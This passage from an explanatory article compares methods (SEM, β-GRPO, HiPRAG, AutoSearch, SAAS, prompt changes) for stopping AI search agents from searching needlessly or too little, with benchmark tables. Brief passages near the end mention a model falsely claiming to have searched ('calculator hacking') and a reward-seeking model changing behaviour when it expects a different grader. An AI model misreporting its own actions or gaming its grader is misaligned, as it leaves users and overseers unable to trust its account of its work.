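| GSM8K | 55.2% | 0.8% | 50.4% | 79.4% |

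SEM nearly eliminated searches on GSM8K, although its training included no questions from that set. The 7B model trained with SEM still searched on 14.6% of the problems. Restraint can therefore transfer to new questions, just as a searching habit can. SEM's accuracy gain over ReSearch on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because ReSearch was unstable in this experiment. A 14B model with search but neither SEM nor ReSearch training scored 83.9%.

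SEM may have taught the models to recognise kinds of question more than to judge what they know. The 7B model searched on 97.5% of HotpotQA questions, although an untrained Qwen2.5 model of that size can answer 28.3% of them from memory, according to *SAAS*.

SEM's rule also penalises searching much more heavily than a 0.1 deduction would. Suppose a model's first answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a search would correct 80% of its wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. Under SEM, stopping earns 0.60 on average and searching earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, because a search after a right answer receives no reward. With a 0.1 deduction instead, searching would earn 0.60 + 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.82, which is better than stopping.

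β-GRPO, which *Search Wisely* introduced in the same month, rewards confident searches. It measures confidence as the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search calls. A correct answer earns the reward only if that probability is above 0.4 or the model didn't search at all.

The researchers started from a 3B model that Search-R1 had already trained, because their reward kept an untrained model from learning to search effectively. They trained one copy with β-GRPO and another with the usual reward. β-GRPO did better on all seven benchmarks, by 1.9 to 4.7 percentage points, and raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 34.4%.

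It only slightly reduced the share of searches that were unnecessary, from 21.1% to 19.9%, while the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The small reduction is unsurprising, since a model can be confident about the wording of a query it doesn't need. For example, a habitual search for who wrote *Hamlet* would probably pass the test easily.

### Checking what the model knows during training

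Later methods check during training whether a search is necessary. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind β-GRPO, had the model divide its work into separate steps and checked each one. For a step with a search, the model was also asked to answer the search query from memory. If it reached the same conclusion as it had with the search, the search was counted as unnecessary. For a step without a search, another language model checked whether the content was correct.

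A correct, properly formatted response earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.4 proportional to the share of steps that passed. Wrong answers earned no bonus, so the model gained nothing by skipping searches and guessing wrong.

HiPRAG reduced needless searches to 2.3% of all searches in a 7B model. The paper compares this with a rate above 27% in earlier work, but that work used a different test of necessity. The same model trained without the bonus had a rate of 5.2%, so the bonus accounted for a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%.

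*AutoSearch* (April 2026) has the model write a provisional answer after each search. Once a provisional answer is right, every further search lowers the reward. Searches up to that point earn more reward when fewer are needed. If the model never gets the answer right, each search still earns a small reward.

In a 3B model, adding this reward cut average searches per question from 3.28 to 1.36, while accuracy rose slightly from 43.3% to 44.3%. The model also began to match the number of searches to the question, making just over one for a single fact and 1.5 to 1.8 when it had to combine several. But it still searched about once for even the simplest questions. The first provisional answer comes after the first search, so the method can't detect questions that need no search.

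*SAAS* addresses the first search too. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without it. The penalty depends on the results:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search lowers the reward.
- If only attempts with search succeed, the model loses reward for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer.
- In all other cases, searches carry no penalty.

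The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, which avoids punishing searches on questions the model always gets wrong. It also begins only after training on outcome reward has stopped improving the model. Without this delay, a 3B model's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

Repeating the attempts throughout training matters because the model's knowledge changes. In an ordinary outcome-reward run, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When the researchers decided before training which questions needed a search and never updated those decisions, the 3B model's accuracy was 42.8%.

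| 7B model trained with | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| Imitation of selected rollouts | 45.7% | 1.56 | 52.5% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

*Averages over seven sets of questions, as measured in* SAAS.

SAAS roughly halved the rate of needless searching compared with Search-R1, including on datasets it was not trained on, such as TriviaQA and PopQA. Still, the model searched on nearly half of the questions it could have answered from memory. SAAS was also less accurate than HiPRAG on some questions, scoring 47.8% on NQ compared with HiPRAG's 56.0%.

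The figures for HiPRAG vary too much between papers to support a firm ranking. *SAAS* reports 2.19 searches per question for a 7B model, while *AutoSearch* reports 1.39. The papers also grade answers differently, but that can't explain the difference in search counts. Comparisons within one paper, where researchers remove one part of their own method, are more reliable.

Zeng and colleagues found similar evidence with mathematics tools. They used a reward that balanced correctness against tool use, which reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7B model and 60.7% in a 32B model without losing accuracy. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, in this case a correct answer with few tool calls over a response with too many. In a 32B model, this cut tool overuse by 82.8% and improved accuracy by 3%.

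### Changing the prompt or the search results

Developers who can't retrain a model can change its instructions. Xie and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on six models, using OverSearchQA, which pairs unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. They told the models that declining to answer was acceptable, showed them examples of when to decline, or had them judge whether a question was answerable before responding.

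They also tried adding ten invented documents for every question to the search engine's collection, all indicating that the question had no answer.

| Change | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstentions | TPC | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 | – |
| Permission to decline | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 | −19% |
| Examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 | −13% |
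| Self-assessment first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 | −2% |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 | +3% |

*Averages for six models. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and TPC that Xie and colleagues report for each model.*

All three prompts improved abstention by at least ten percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two, though some models lost more. Permission to decline lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 71.3% to 65.8%, and self-assessment lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 71.7% to 65.6%.

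The fall in TPC, the average cost per correct response, overstates how much work the prompts saved, because TPC also falls when a model searches just as often but correctly declines to answer more often. Multiplying TPC by the share of correct responses gives the cost per question, which the self-assessment prompt hardly changed. Much of the saving from the other two prompts came from GPT-4o-mini, whose cost per question fell by more than half. Xie and colleagues don't report the number of searches under each prompt, so cost per question is only an indirect measure of searching.

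The added documents raised correct abstentions by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search engine ranked them too low or that other documents outnumbered them. This approach could do little to reduce searching, because the model has to search before it can find the warning. It mainly limits the harm that a needless search does to the answer.

### Which fixes address the cause?

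The fixes act at four points between training and use:

| Where it acts | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | SAAS penalises searches when memory is enough | Changes which behaviour training strengthens |
| Training data | Preference pairs favour correct answers with fewer tool calls | Changes which behaviour the model imitates or prefers |
| System prompt | The developer tells the model that it may decline to answer | Changes behaviour while the instruction is present |
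| Application | The developer limits or withholds the search tool | Prevents searches but leaves the tendency to search |

Changing the reward or the training data can remove a cause of needless searching. If a model searches because it earned a bonus for every tool call, developers need to remove the bonus. If the habit survived on easy questions because training rewarded only the outcome, penalizing needless searches on those questions can weaken it. Filtering needless searches out of fine-tuning examples stops the next model from copying them. OpenAI changed both the reward and the training data to reduce ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, whereas its instruction in Codex only suppressed the mentions without removing their cause.

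Fixing the reward doesn't necessarily fix the motive, though. A reward-seeking model might go back to searching when it expects a different grader.

Prompts and limits are still useful because they work immediately. A lower limit on searches can cut costs without reducing accuracy, as it did for o4-mini. But a limit of one still allows a needless search, and a limit of zero blocks useful ones, such as a search for last night's football score. An application can be more selective by using a separate classifier to decide which questions get a search. *SAAS* cites the example of Adaptive-RAG, which trains a small classifier to judge how complex a question is. The classifier can also misjudge questions, and it doesn't change the chat model's own tendency to search unnecessarily.

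None of these fixes suits calculator hacking well, which Williams and colleagues found more often in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. A search penalty might reduce how often the model opens the browser, but a calculation can be worth doing. The reward would have to penalise the model for falsely claiming to have searched.

### Can penalties cause too little searching?

A model that has learned to avoid searches may guess when it doesn't know the answer, or repeat a fact that has since changed. The failed fixed-penalty run in *SAAS* shows this risk is real. Wu and colleagues provide more detailed evidence by training four versions of a 3B model, each with a different bonus.

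| What the bonus discouraged | Accuracy | Needless searches | Errors in steps without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missed searches | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

*Needless searches are a share of all searches. Errors are a share of the steps in which the model did not search.*

Penalising only needless searches made errors more common in the steps without a search and slightly lowered accuracy. Penalising missed searches as well reduced needless searches by the same amount and raised accuracy by almost five points. The damage therefore came from the one-sided reward, and developers can avoid it by penalising both faults.

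Missed searches seem to have hurt accuracy more than needless ones in this experiment, since discouraging only missed searches produced most of the gain. However, the measure of missed searches also counts reasoning errors that a search might not have prevented.

Some models search too little even without a penalty. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no tool calls on mathematics problems that they almost never solved without tools. In most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, missed searches outnumbered needless ones. Penalising every search in such a model would make it miss more of the searches it needs.

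The better results for AutoSearch and SAAS show that a model can search less without becoming less accurate overall, but they don't rule out an increase in outdated answers. Both methods used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and fixed reference answers for training and testing. SAAS counts a question as needing no search if the model's answer from memory matches the reference answer, even if the correct answer has since changed. Training could then teach the model to answer from memory when it should search.

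To prevent this, developers could train the model on facts that have changed since its earlier training data ended, with up-to-date reference answers. Attempts from memory would then fail and attempts with search could succeed, so SAAS would not penalise the first search. Developers could test the result on Kale's benchmark of fixed and changed facts. If the method worked, the model would search less for fixed facts it knows and as often as before for changed facts.
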